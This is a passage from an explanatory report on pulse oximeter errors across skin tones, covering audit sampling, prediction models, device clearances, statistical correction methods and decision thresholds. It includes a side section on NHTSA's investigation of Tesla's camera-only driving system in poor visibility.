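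Testing one group less often does not alone cause this. If staff tested half as many sick dark-skinned patients and half as many well ones, the rate among those tested would stay at 40%. Wong and colleagues found that staff took arterial samples in a smaller share of Black patients' hospital stays, but that finding alone doesn't show which way the audit would be wrong.

Random sampling removes the distortion because the choice of whom to test no longer depends on how the patient looks. A hospital can also sample on a fixed schedule, such as at six every morning from every patient who already has a tube in an artery, but the result then applies only to patients ill enough to have one. To reduce the number of needle sticks, a hospital can test a larger share of the patients for whom the answer matters most. It might test a random fifth of patients with readings of 92% to 96% and one in fifty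 of those with higher readings, then count each result from the first group five times and each from the second fifty times to estimate the rate for the whole ward.

In principle, an auditor could weight old records in the same way, but they would need to know how likely staff were to test each patient. That depended on what staff noticed at the bedside, much of which they never wrote down.

Blood samples that staff take because of a low reading can also make an oximeter that reads too high appear to read too low. For example, if a stable patient has a true saturation of 94% and the oximeter reads one point too high on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points, the screen shows 92% or less only when the random error is −3 or lower. In those cases the random error averages −3.9. If staff draw blood only then and the auditor pairs each sample with the reading that prompted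 it, the oximeter appears to read 2.9 points too low. Staff can avoid this error by recording a fresh reading when they draw blood, as the research staff in EquiOx did.

### Predicting the error from bedside data

A hospital can't draw blood from everyone, so it would help to know whose oximeter reading is probably too high. In *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, Sato, Ito and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when the oximeter's oxygen saturation reading (SpO2) is at least 3 points above the saturation measured in arterial blood (SaO2). Its inputs are SpO2, age, sex, body mass index, race, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, and whether the patient is on a ventilator or on drugs that raise blood pressure.

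The training data were 19,804 pairs of measurements from 4,781 admissions in the American eICU database. SpO2 was at least 3 points too high in 26.4% of the pairs. The share was 25% in white patients, 31% in Black patients and 42% in Asian patients, though only 521 pairs came from Asian patients. Low blood pressure, low temperature and fast breathing made an overestimate more likely, which fits the evidence that oximeters work less well when little blood reaches the fingers.

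The best version, which combines many small decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.73 on the fifth of the pairs set aside for testing. On records from the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, it scored 0.56, little better than guessing. After the researchers adjusted it on that hospital's records from 2008 to 2013, it scored 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.72) on those from 2014 to 2019.

Such a score is less useful the more false alerts it produces. The table below assumes 1,000 readings, 264 of them at least 3 points too high, and an alert level that catches 80% of these. It also assumes the model's scores follow normal curves of equal width for accurate and inaccurate readings.

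| Setting | AUC | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same database | 0.73 | 211 | 361 | 37% |
| New hospital, after adjustment | 0.70 | 211 | 397 | 35% |
| New hospital, unchanged | 0.56 | 211 | 541 | 28% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 211 | 589 | 26% |

An AUC of 0.70 is not good enough for an alert that interrupts staff. Such an alert would go off for about 60% of readings and be wrong almost two times out of three. Many of the correct alerts would also be unimportant, because the model predicts the size of the error, not hidden hypoxaemia. An SpO2 of 100% with an SaO2 of 97% counts as a discrepancy, but the patient has plenty of oxygen. The median SpO2 among the discrepant pairs was 99%.

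A hospital that has already decided how many samples to take could still use the model to help choose whom to test. In the example, 608 blood tests chosen by the adjusted model would find 211 overestimates, compared with about 160 for the same number chosen at random. The hospital would need its own reference measurements for the adjustment to get even this benefit. The researchers had 5,953 pairs from the Boston hospital's earlier years.

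The model is meant to suggest who needs a blood test, but all of those pairs came from patients whose doctors had already ordered one, so its accuracy in everyone else is unknown. Sato and colleagues recommend using it alongside clinical judgement and confirmatory blood tests. They note that an earlier model by Ren and colleagues reached about 0.83, but that model instead predicted whether arterial oxygen pressure was low relative to the fraction of oxygen the patient was breathing, and it used that fraction as an input.

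### A car that must recognise poor visibility

A camera's output is also limited in what it can reveal. An image with no car in it can come from an empty road or from a camera blinded by glare, and a driving system that mistakes glare for an empty road will carry on at speed. The image usually contains clues, such as washed-out areas or missing contrast, that software can use to judge whether the camera is working properly.

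The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system detects degraded camera views well enough. FSD steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies entirely on cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. Radar could have provided a measurement with different weaknesses, because sun glare doesn't affect radio waves and fog affects them much less than light. Extra cameras facing the same way are a poor substitute because the same fog obscures their view.

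NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began in October 2024 with four crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had started work on an update in June 2024, and later concluded that it might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

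Nine crashes show that the software can fail, but not how often it does. Investigators usually hear of a failure only when it leads to a crash, just as clinicians discover hidden hypoxaemia only when someone orders a blood test. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

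In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures that would allow a proper audit. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how many times two versions of the software were right and wrong, with and without degraded visibility, and which cut-off they used. It also asks for the miles driven with FSD, the time between an obstruction appearing and the driver getting an alert, and any conditions the system cannot recognise.

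A more sensitive detector also produces more false alerts, so several of NHTSA's questions concern how Tesla balanced sensitivity against false alerts. In 2024 Tesla changed the warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. It also wants to know whether changes that reduced needless braking made the software miss more cases of poor visibility. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

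Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). As far as public records show, NHTSA had done neither by early December 2026.

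## Correcting the reading

A manufacturer can make an oximeter's readings more accurate by changing the light source, processing or calibration. Once the device has produced a reading, a hospital or its software can only adjust the number, using other information about the patient and the device.

### Changes inside the device

One way is to remove the cause of the offset, as Pologe and colleagues did by replacing the LEDs with lasers.

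Adding wavelengths leaves the pigment's effect in place but measures it. An ordinary oximeter has one ratio, R, so it can solve for one unknown, the true saturation x. If pigment also affects R, there are two unknowns, and a third wavelength supplies the second ratio that the device needs. Let m run from 0 for the lightest skin to 1 for the darkest. If the first pair of wavelengths gives a reading r₁ = x + 3m and the second pair gives r₂ = x + m, then, ignoring random error,

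x = (3r₂ − r₁)/2

For a patient with the darkest skin and a true saturation of 92%, the readings are 95% and 93%, and the formula returns 92% without needing the patient's skin colour as an input.

The method removes the offset but increases random error. If r₁ and r₂ have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the result has a standard deviation of 3.2. If pigment raised the second reading by 2m instead of m, the formula would be x = 3r₂ − 2r₁ and the standard deviation would be 7.2. Extra wavelengths therefore help only if pigment affects their readings by very different amounts.

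New processing can also use information that an oximeter already collects. In the earlier table of pigment's ideal effect, R stayed at 0.8, but the steady red light fell from 50% of the steady infrared light to 28%. A device that uses only R discards the information about pigment in that ratio. The ratio is an imperfect guide to pigment because finger thickness and LED brightness also affect it.

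More varied calibration volunteers help less than one might expect, because a single curve fitted to a mix of skin tones only splits the error between the groups. Masimo says it calibrated its SET technology on nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people. The early results of INSPIRE, which tested SET, fit this pattern in that a gap between skin tones remained, but neither group's typical reading was too high. Varied volunteers help more once a device measures something related to pigment, because the manufacturer needs people of every skin tone to learn how the curve should depend on that measurement.

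### The evidence behind three clearances in 2026

In 2026 the FDA cleared new oximetry products from Medtronic, Philips and Masimo. Clearance means the agency considers a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a lower standard than showing that the product is equally accurate across skin tones. The manufacturers write the public summaries of their own applications.

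Medtronic's Nell-EQ is a new processor for its Nellcor oximeters. Innolitics' *Capnostream™35 Portable Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)* (2026) reproduces a summary for one monitor that contains the processor. The summary describes a calibration that uses "additional patient-specific optical inputs" as well as the usual ratios, but does not name these inputs. Medtronic tested the processor with sensors already on sale, so any improvement comes from the processing.

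Medtronic (2026) reported an ARMS of 1.33 to 1.69 points, depending on the sensor, in three laboratory studies with 71 volunteers. Twenty of them had dark skin, which the company defined as 8 to 10 on the Monk scale. The announcement did not give the average error for each skin-tone group. According to the clearance summary, every group met the accuracy specification, but the figures are only in the product's labelling.

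The specification is an ARMS of 2 points without motion. If the random error has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a group's readings could also be offset by 1.4 points, almost as much as the biggest skin-tone gap in EXAKT, and still just meet the specification. The older monitor had the same specification, so meeting it doesn't show that the new processor is better.

According to a summary the FDA (2026) published, Philips redesigned a reusable finger clip by slightly moving the light source and detector and switching to a calibration curve it already used in other sensors. A different curve alone can't close the gap, because it converts a given R to the same reading whatever the patient's skin colour. Any reduction in the gap would have to come from moving the light source and detector.

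The summary reports an overall ARMS of 3 points or less in healthy volunteers at one centre. It calls the test population "large and diverse" but doesn't give its size or results by skin tone. Philips (2026) gives better figures from its own unpublished data, with an ARMS of 1.6 and accuracy that varied by less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin. That comparison covers only SaO2 from 85% to 100%, and earlier volunteer studies found the largest errors below 85%.

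It is also unclear whether the half-point refers to ARMS or to the average error. If it refers to ARMS, the offset could be larger. With a random error of 1.5 points, an offset of 1.3 points raises ARMS only from 1.5 to just under 2. Philips told MedTech Dive that its earlier sensors were also accurate when it checked them after the pandemic.

Masimo's smartSET seems to be a different kind of product. *FDA clears Masimo wearable monitor to detect opioid-related breathing risk* (Shryock, 2026) describes it as SET signal processing combined with AI that looks for patterns across several measurements. Masimo (2026) announced an FDA clearance for smartSET on 17 October and called it a breakthrough in pulse oximetry. On the same day, EconoTimes' *Masimo Says FDA Cleared AFib Detection for Radius VSM Monitor* (2026) reported the clearance of a feature that detects an irregular heartbeat. Software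 that looks for signs of illness in the readings does not correct them, so any offset in the readings also enters its analysis. There seems to be no public evidence that smartSET reduces the effect of skin colour.

Nell-EQ and the new Philips clip also seem to have had no independent tests yet. The evidence on older products shows why such tests matter. Masimo has cited a retrospective study of SET in 75 volunteers, and Masimo employees wrote the follow-up analysis, according to MedTech Dive. Medtronic's *nellcor skin tone comparative evidence information sheet* notes that in another study of SET, only 4 of 579 patients had one of the three darkest skin tones on a ten-step scale. Medtronic also says that Nellcor missed 74% fewer cases of hypoxaemia than SET in volunteers with dark skin and low blood flow. Medtronic did not fund the outside laboratory that produced the data, but the company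 chose which comparison to advertise.

Leeb and colleagues found that the performance of fingertip oximeters at times contradicted manufacturers' claims, as Nonin's *Clinical Evidence* notes. Nonin makes oximeters too.

### Subtracting an offset or estimating the true value

The simplest way to correct a reading after it leaves the device is to subtract the average error for the patient's group. If one oximeter model reads 1.5 points too high on average on dark skin, software can subtract 1.5 from those patients' readings. This brings the group's average error to zero but does not change the random error.

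Regression calibration goes further and replaces the reading with the expected true value:

x̂ = E(x | r, z)

Here x̂ is the estimate, E means the average, and z stands for other data such as breathing rate, skin tone and the model of oximeter. To find the rule, researchers take a set of patients with reference measurements and fit SaO2 to r and z. If true saturation and random error are both normally distributed and z only identifies the group, the rule is

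x̂ = μ + λ(r − b − μ), with λ = var(x)/(var(x) + var(e))

where μ is the average true saturation and λ is the fraction that shrank the fitted slope in the earlier example. Take a μ of 95%, standard deviations of 3 points for true saturation and 2 for random error, and an offset of 1.5. A reading of 92% becomes 90.5% by subtraction and 91.9% by regression calibration.

The two answers differ because subtraction is right on average for patients with the same true saturation, while regression calibration is right on average for patients with the same reading. Some of those with a low reading have it partly by chance.

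Regression calibration is useful for preparing a model's training data. If the random error is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, a model trained on the calibrated values x̂ recovers the true slope instead of the flattened one.

Feeding x̂ into an existing cut-off without adjusting the cut-off can do harm. With the figures above, a rule that acts at 92% or below misses a patient whose true saturation is 90% about 16% of the time after subtraction. With x̂, it misses the same patient 37% of the time, because the method pulls low readings towards 95%. The hospital would have to raise the cut-off to 92.9% to keep the miss rate at 16%.

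### Tracking one patient's offset

Both methods use an average offset for a group, although patients within a group differ. A state estimator can estimate the offset of one patient. It treats x and b as unknowns and updates an estimate of each, along with its uncertainty, as measurements arrive. The standard version for normally distributed errors is the Kalman filter.

Ordinary readings measure only the sum of the true saturation x and the sensor's offset b, so they cannot separate the two. For example, an estimator might start with x at 95%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and b at 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Its predicted reading is then 96%. If a stable patient's readings average 93%, the estimator divides the 3-point difference between x and b in proportion to their variances, 9 and 2.25, lowering its estimate of x by 2.4 points and its estimate of b by 0.6. More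 readings make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they never change this division, which depends entirely on the starting assumptions.

A blood sample does separate them. Let d be the difference between the reading and SaO2 at the moment of the draw, b̂ the current estimate of the offset, V the variance of that estimate, and N the variance of the random errors in d. The update is

w = V/(V + N)

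new b̂ = b̂ + w(d − b̂)

new V = (1 − w)V

The second patient in the opening example had an oximeter reading of 95% at a true saturation of 92%. Before the sample, the estimated offset b̂ is 1 point and its variance V is 1.5², or 2.25. The reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points and the laboratory value one of 0.5, so N is 4 + 0.25, or 4.25. The weight w is 2.25/6.5, or 0.35. Since the difference d is 3, the new estimate of the offset is 1 + 0.35 × (3 − 1), or 1.7 points, and its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The next time the oximeter shows 95%, the software reports 93.3% instead of 94%.

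One sample moves the estimate only a third of the way because chance could explain much of the difference. Averaging several readings taken around the time of the draw helps if their random errors are independent. If averaging cuts the standard deviation from 2 points to 1, w rises to 0.64 and the software reports 92.7%. Reducing the uncertainty in the offset to half a point would take about 15 samples if each is paired with a single reading, or four or five if each is paired with an average.

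Even then the estimate would not stay accurate for long, because a patient's blood flow changes and nurses move the clip. The estimator allows for this by increasing V over time. If V grows by 0.05 an hour, then 12 hours after the first sample the standard deviation is back to 1.4, close to where it started. And if the offset grows by 0.1 for each point that saturation falls, a sample at 97% underestimates the offset at 87% by one point.

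The method is best suited to intensive care, where staff regularly take blood samples through an arterial line. It would be especially useful with an automated oxygen controller, which otherwise shifts the patient's true saturation by the full sensor offset. A controller with integral action that uses the corrected reading, r − b̂, holds true saturation at the target minus (b − b̂), so only the uncorrected part of the offset affects the patient. Some continuous glucose monitors make a similar correction when the wearer enters a finger-prick result.

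### Why a shift cannot make detection equal

Correcting each group's readings for its average error, even if that average were known exactly, would still leave a difference in accuracy between groups whose errors have different spreads. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) showed this with 218,000 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 readings from the American eICU database. The average error was 1.58 points in white patients and 2.60 in Black patients. Errors exceeded 10 points in 4.9% of pairs from white patients and 8.1% of pairs from Black patients.

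The researchers then tested a rule that detects hypoxaemia, which they defined as an SaO2 below 88%, from a single oximeter reading below a cut-off:

| Patients | Cut-off | Hypoxaemia detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

At the same cut-off, the rule did worse for Black patients on both detection and false alarms. Raising their cut-off by two points, which has the same effect as subtracting two points from their readings, almost equalised detection. But their false-alarm rate rose to 4.0%, 1.6 times the rate for white patients. No cut-off for Black patients makes both rates match those for white patients.

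Moving the cut-off cannot undo the effect of larger random error, even when the sensor has no offset. Suppose patients have a true oxygen saturation of either 86% or 94%, and a rule acts on readings of 90% or below. If random error has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the rule misses 15% of the patients at 86% and raises a false alarm for 15% of those at 94%. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, both rates are 19%. Moving the cut-off to 90.7% brings the misses back to 15% but raises false alarms to 23%.

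The wider spread means that patients at 86% and 94% more often have the same reading. Subtracting a constant from both readings leaves them equal, so it can't distinguish the patients. Adding random error to white patients' readings could equalise the groups, but it would help nobody. The only useful remedy is more information, from a better device, a blood sample or other signs such as breathing rate.

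Oximeters also read higher on average for Asian patients than for white patients, but in their case a shift of about one point brought both detection and false alarm rates close to those for white patients. This result is tentative because the data included only about one-twentieth as many Asian patients as white patients.

Patwari and colleagues give two possible reasons for the wider spread in Black patients. Melanin weakens the red signal, so noise affects the reading more. And people whom American hospitals record as Black have a wide range of skin tones, so pooling them mixes different offsets. Correcting for measured skin tone could remove only the second kind of spread. If the offsets due to pigment had a standard deviation of 1.5 points among Black patients, removing them would reduce a total spread of 4.5 points only to 4.2. EXAKT did measure skin tone and still found that readings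 were less informative on darker skin.

Another weakness of the two-point shift is that the gap between Black and white patients' average errors varies with the reading, so no single constant can match it. The gap was 0.93 points when SpO2 was 97% or more, and about 1.7 points when it was between 87% and 96%. A correction could vary with the reading too, but the difference in spread would remain.

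### Race, measured pigment or no correction

Patwari and colleagues object to correcting by race for more than statistical reasons. A person may belong to more than one racial group, and race is not the same as skin colour. They also note that American medicine has used race-based adjustments to justify giving Black patients less care. For years, for example, American laboratories raised their estimates of kidney function for Black patients by about 16% to 21%, depending on the formula, which could delay a place on the transplant list. In 2021 a national task force of kidney specialists recommended dropping the adjustment.

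An oximeter correction would work in the other direction, since lowering the readings would make more Black patients eligible for treatment. But it would still be wrong for many individuals. In the earlier example, dark skin adds two points to the reading, and 60% of Black patients and 5% of white patients have dark skin. The average offsets are then 1.2 and 0.1 points, and subtracting them gives:

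| Patient | Error before | Error after correction by race |
|---|---|---|
| Black, dark skin | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Black, lighter skin | 0 | −1.2 |
| White, dark skin | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| White, lighter skin | 0 | −0.1 |

The correction helps the first group, creates an error in the second and does almost nothing for the third.

The argument for correcting a reading is that ignoring a known offset also harms people. A single calibration curve is not neutral if most of its data came from light-skinned volunteers. Patwari and colleagues cite a 2021 *BMJ* article by Keir Philip and two colleagues as suggesting that clinicians could allow for the difference in average error. If a doctor knows that a patient's oximeter probably reads two points too high and ignores this, the doctor is choosing to miss more cases of hypoxaemia.

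Correcting by measured skin tone avoids using race as a stand-in, but it needs a reliable measurement. *Utility of skin tone on pulse oximetry in critically ill patients* measured skin tone in 128 patients with six methods, which gave differing results, so a patient's correction could depend on which method the hospital used. The study did not determine how much of the oximeter's error comes from skin tone and how much from other factors.

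EquiOx suggests that the other factors matter. After adjustment, the average error was −2.4 points in white patients, −1.5 in Black patients and −1.4 in Asian patients, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*. If pigment were the only cause, one would expect the gap with white patients to be smaller for Asian patients than for Black patients, since Asian patients have lighter skin on average. Subtracting the study's half-point difference in error between dark and light skin would have left much of the racial gap.

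The right amount to subtract also depends on the device. In EXAKT, the gap was 1.5 points for the most affected model and 0.6 points for the least affected. A hospital that subtracted 1.5 points from the least affected model's readings would make them 0.9 points too low relative to those of light-skinned patients.

Another option is to keep the reading and change the rules that use it. Ali Azarbarzin, whose group found that oximeters may understate drops in oxygen during sleep apnoea in Black patients, argues for changing the measurements rather than the diagnostic thresholds. In the earlier calculation, a true drop of 4 points appeared as 3.4, so a 3.4% threshold would count the missed events for a patient with exactly that error, but it would count too many in a Black patient whose oximeter was accurate. Doctors, insurers and researchers also use the same readings for different purposes,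 so each would need a new threshold, whereas a better measurement would help them all.

A device that corrects from its own light signals avoids most of these objections, because it needs no racial category or separate skin measurement and can adjust to the individual finger. But this solution depends on manufacturers publishing results showing that it works. Until then, a patient's own blood samples are a better basis for correction than any group average. Without blood samples, correcting by measured skin tone is defensible if the data come from the same model of oximeter, and correcting by race is the weakest choice.

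### When a correction stops being right

Any correction applies to a particular device, its software and a kind of patient. If one of these changes, the correction can itself bias the readings. For example, if a hospital subtracts 1.5 points from readings on dark skin and then buys oximeters that read only 0.3 points too high, the corrected readings will be 1.2 points too low. Nobody will notice without new reference measurements.

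Such a change can be hard to see in the records. The redesigned Philips clip has the same model numbers as the old one, M1196A and M1196T, but uses a different calibration curve. A hospital that replaces its clips as they wear out could have both versions in use and be unable to tell from the model number which one produced a reading. Medtronic's monitor is likewise still called the Capnostream 35 with the new processor. If a manufacturer's update corrects for pigment and the hospital keeps subtracting its own figure, the reading is corrected twice.

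Regression calibration is especially sensitive to a change of patients, because its formula includes their average saturation. The estimate of 91.9% in the earlier example assumed an average of 95%. If a wave of sicker patients arrives with an average of 92% and the same spread, the right estimate for the same reading is 91.0%. The old formula's estimate is then 0.9 points too high, at a time when more patients are short of oxygen. Subtracting the offset doesn't depend on the average, but it fails if the offset differs in the new patients, as it may when their blood flow is poor.

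Correcting the readings can also disrupt a model that learned from the old ones. One example is the warning system that lowers its estimate of the odds of deterioration by 10% for each extra point of SpO2. If new oximeters read 1.5 points lower on patients with dark skin, its estimate for them rises by about 17%, although they are no sicker than before. This may be an improvement if the model did not adjust for the old offset, but a model that had learned to compensate for skin tone would now correct for an error that the new oximeters no longer make.

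Retraining the model on readings from the new device solves this, but a hospital needs months of records first. In the meantime, it can convert the new readings back to the old scale for the model while showing staff the corrected ones. To do this, it needs to compare the two devices on the same patients and store the raw reading, the correction and the device version separately. If it stores only the corrected number, it can't undo a correction that later proves wrong.

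## Choosing an action when the reading may be wrong

Even a corrected reading can be off by a point or two. A system can allow for this by judging each action against every true value that could have produced the reading, giving more likely values more weight. In the earlier notation, it picks the action a with the highest weighted average of G(a, x) over the true values x that fit the reading r.

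Take the choice between treating a patient and waiting. Let p be the chance that the patient is short of oxygen, L the loss that treatment would then avert, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it. Waiting costs pL on average and treating costs (1 − p)H, so treating is better when

p > H/(H + L)

Pauker and Kassirer first described this threshold in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. If L is 20 and H is 5, the threshold is 20%. A system that only compares its best estimate with a cut-off does not act until p is about 50%, as if the two mistakes were equally bad.

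### When a confirming measurement is worth its cost

A hospital can also take an arterial sample before deciding. Let C be the cost of the sample, including pain, staff time and the risk of injury. If the sample always reveals the problem and treatment then averts the whole loss, sampling is better than waiting when

pL > C

In the Michigan letter, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients with pulse oximeter readings of 92% to 96% had occult hypoxaemia. If missing a case does 20 times as much harm as taking a blood sample, a sample is justified when the chance of occult hypoxaemia is above 5%. The same reading therefore justifies a sample for a Black patient but not for a white patient. If the hospital ignores race, the combined rate is 5.3%, which is just enough to justify sampling everyone in that range.

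When p is high enough, the hospital should treat without waiting for a sample. With an H of 5, the average costs are:

| Chance of hidden hypoxaemia | Wait | Sample first | Treat at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.72 | 1 | 4.82 |
| 11.7% | 2.34 | 1 | 4.42 |
| 85% | 17 | 1 | 0.75 |

Sampling is the cheapest choice when p is between 5% and 80%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when a test is available, the single treatment threshold, here 20%, splits into a lower one for testing and an upper one for treating without a test. A less accurate test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile.

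The values 20, 5 and 1 are only illustrative, and doctors have no agreed way to set them. The loss could be the harm to a patient whom the hospital sends home after a falsely reassuring reading of 92%. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, describes this danger. The result for Black patients also depends on the other assumptions. If the sample reveals 95% of cases and treatment averts half the loss, the gain falls from 2.34 to 1.11. If instead a nurse would have caught 70% of the cases anyway, the gain falls to 0.70, and the sample is no longer worth taking. A ward that relies on software alone therefore has more reason to take samples than one where nurses watch patients closely.

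The rates may be too high for a typical patient, because many came from patients whose doctors already had a reason to order a sample. *A multicentre prospective observational study comparing arterial blood gas values* covers 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, most of them outpatients or on ordinary or high-dependency wards. No patient with an SpO2 of 92% or more had an SaO2 below 90%. Even if the true rate in such patients were 1%, taking a sample would gain only 0.2.

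A range of 92% to 96% also combines very different risks. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* gives a formula for the chance that SaO2 is below 88% at a particular reading:

p = 1 − Φ((r − 88 − b)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the group's average error and σ is the standard deviation of its errors. At a reading of 94%, p is 14% for Black patients and 7% for white patients, so both groups should have a sample. At 95%, the figures are 9.6% and 4.2%, so only Black patients should. The formula treats all true saturations as equally common, which overstates the risk on a ward where few patients are hypoxaemic. But its limits for a 5% risk are about 94% for white patients and 96% for Black patients, close to the 94% and 97% that Wong and colleagues found in hospital records.

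### Sampling everyone or sampling near the cut-off

More sampling burdens patients and staff. Wong and colleagues call it "invasive and inefficient" and regard it as a stopgap until oximeters improve. Their data show how much a hospital can save by sampling only patients with lower readings. The table combines their four racial groups and again uses an L of 20:

| SpO2 | Patients | Hidden hypoxaemia | Samples per case found | Expected gain per sample |
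|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% to 92% | 7,629 | 24% | 4 | 4.8 |
| 93% to 96% | 22,353 | 7.6% | 13 | 1.5 |
| 97% to 100% | 57,989 | 3.3% | 31 | 0.65 |

Sampling everyone would take 87,971 samples. Sampling only patients with readings of 96% or less would take about a third as many and find about two thirds of the cases. These shares are approximate, because the published rates imply about 11% more cases than the paper's total.

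If a sample has a burden of 1, the higher readings don't justify taking one. If the burden doubles to 2, perhaps because the patient has no tube in an artery and needs a needle, the break-even risk rises to 10%. Wong and colleagues estimate a 10% risk at a reading of about 93% for white patients and 95% or 96% for Black patients.

A single limit of 96% would miss about 42% of the hidden cases in Black patients and 30% of those in white patients, because more of the Black patients' cases occur at high readings. Extending sampling to Black patients with readings of 97% or more would take about 23 samples for each case found. That is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 23 times as bad as taking a sample.

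### Safety margins and the worst plausible offset

A hospital can also act without a sample but move the cut-off to allow for error. The next table shows how this affects a rule meant to catch patients whose true saturation is 92% or less. The random error has a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Cut-off | Missed at a true 90%, b = 0 | Missed at a true 90%, b = 1.5 | False alarms at a true 95%, b = 0 | False alarms at a true 95%, b = 1.5 |
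|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 16% | 40% | 7% | 1% |
| 93.5% | 4% | 16% | 23% | 7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4% | 50% | 23% |

A margin of 1.5 points brings the miss rate for patients with the offset back to 16%, but more than triples the false alarms for patients without it. Martin and colleagues found the same trade-off across oximeter models. Models that tended to read too low missed fewer cases of hypoxaemia but raised more false alarms.

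When staff or a controller adjust a patient's oxygen, the margin for sensor error is a higher saturation target, which results in excess oxygen. According to Lellouche and colleagues, a margin of 1.5 points increases oxygen flow by about half. For patients whose oximeters are accurate, all of that extra oxygen is unnecessary. Al-Halawani and colleagues report a similar drawback with Jubran and Tobin's separate targets of 92% and 95%, which made it harder to correct hypoxaemia without giving too much oxygen.

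A more accurate sensor allows a smaller margin. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* describes how researchers chose a target of 90% to 94% for an oxygen trial in Kenya, Malawi and Rwanda. They wanted to conserve oxygen but knew that oximeters can read too high on dark skin, so they kept the moderate target and chose oximeters with better evidence of accuracy across skin tones. They suggest that hospitals using poor or little-studied oximeters may want a higher range.

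The most cautious margin is the worst plausible offset. If an oximeter might read up to 3 points too high, the hospital acts at a reading of 95% to catch patients whose true level is 92%. This makes sense when a miss is catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm. It is too cautious when the worst offset is rare or the alarm leads to a risky treatment. With a cut-off of 95%, half of an accurate oximeter's readings from a patient whose true level is 95% are false alarms.

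Worst-case planning also gives no clear answer when errors in both directions are dangerous. Suppose a glucose sensor may read up to 40 mg/dL too high or too low. To keep the true value at 110 or above, an insulin controller must aim for a reading of 150. But if the sensor reads 40 too low, the true value settles at 190. Moving the target shifts both extremes but leaves them 80 mg/dL apart, and only a better measurement can bring them closer.

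### Handing the decision to a person

Handing a decision to a nurse helps if the nurse can get information the system lacks, such as whether the patient is struggling for breath. If the nurse sees only the same reading, the error remains.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment using a sensor on the patient. It recommends that when a device hands over control, it show the reason, how much treatment it has given, the recent vital signs and how to resolve the problem. It also recommends that designers allow for the time a person needs to react. The guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking it.

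When the reading is in doubt, the nurse also needs to know the range of likely true values and when someone last checked the sensor. In the earlier example, after one blood sample, the software reported 93.3% when the oximeter showed 95%. The remaining uncertainty in the offset and the random error together have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the true value is probably between 89% and 98%. Showing this range and when the blood sample was taken gives the nurse a reason to examine the patient that "95%" alone does not.

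The display should also show how much oxygen the patient is getting, because a controller can hide deterioration by supplying more. *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* says these controllers must sound an alarm when the oxygen supplied changes substantially and consistently, but the study did not specifically test such alarms.

An automated system need not hand control to its user often. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users of an automated insulin system, who left automatic mode 0.9 times a week on average. The system triggered 0.4 exits a week, and the users triggered the rest.

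A system's own uncertainty estimate is a poor trigger for handing over a decision when the sensor reading is biased. Yu and colleagues' ventilator policy calculates an uncertainty score that can serve as a warning flag. In training, a high score strengthens the penalty on actions that clinicians did not take. But if an oximeter reads 95% for a patient whose oxygen saturation is 92%, the policy receives a reading that was common in its training data, so the offset alone is unlikely to raise the score.

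### Limits on controllers

A designer can limit how much treatment a controller gives at one time, how fast it changes the treatment and how much it gives in total. In the earlier paracetamol example, one extra unit of insulin lowered true blood sugar from 110 to 60. If the designer had capped the extra insulin at 0.4 units, it would have fallen only to 90. The cap also weakens the response to a real rise. If blood sugar climbs from 110 to 160, the capped dose lowers it only to 140.

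Insulin systems often limit "insulin on board", the insulin still active from earlier doses. In *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) adjust this limit for meals and fasting to stop the controller from overreacting. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* describes a layer that multiplies the controller's dose by a number between 0 and 1 to keep active insulin below a limit. Such a limit works best if it depends on past doses and not on the sensor that may be wrong.

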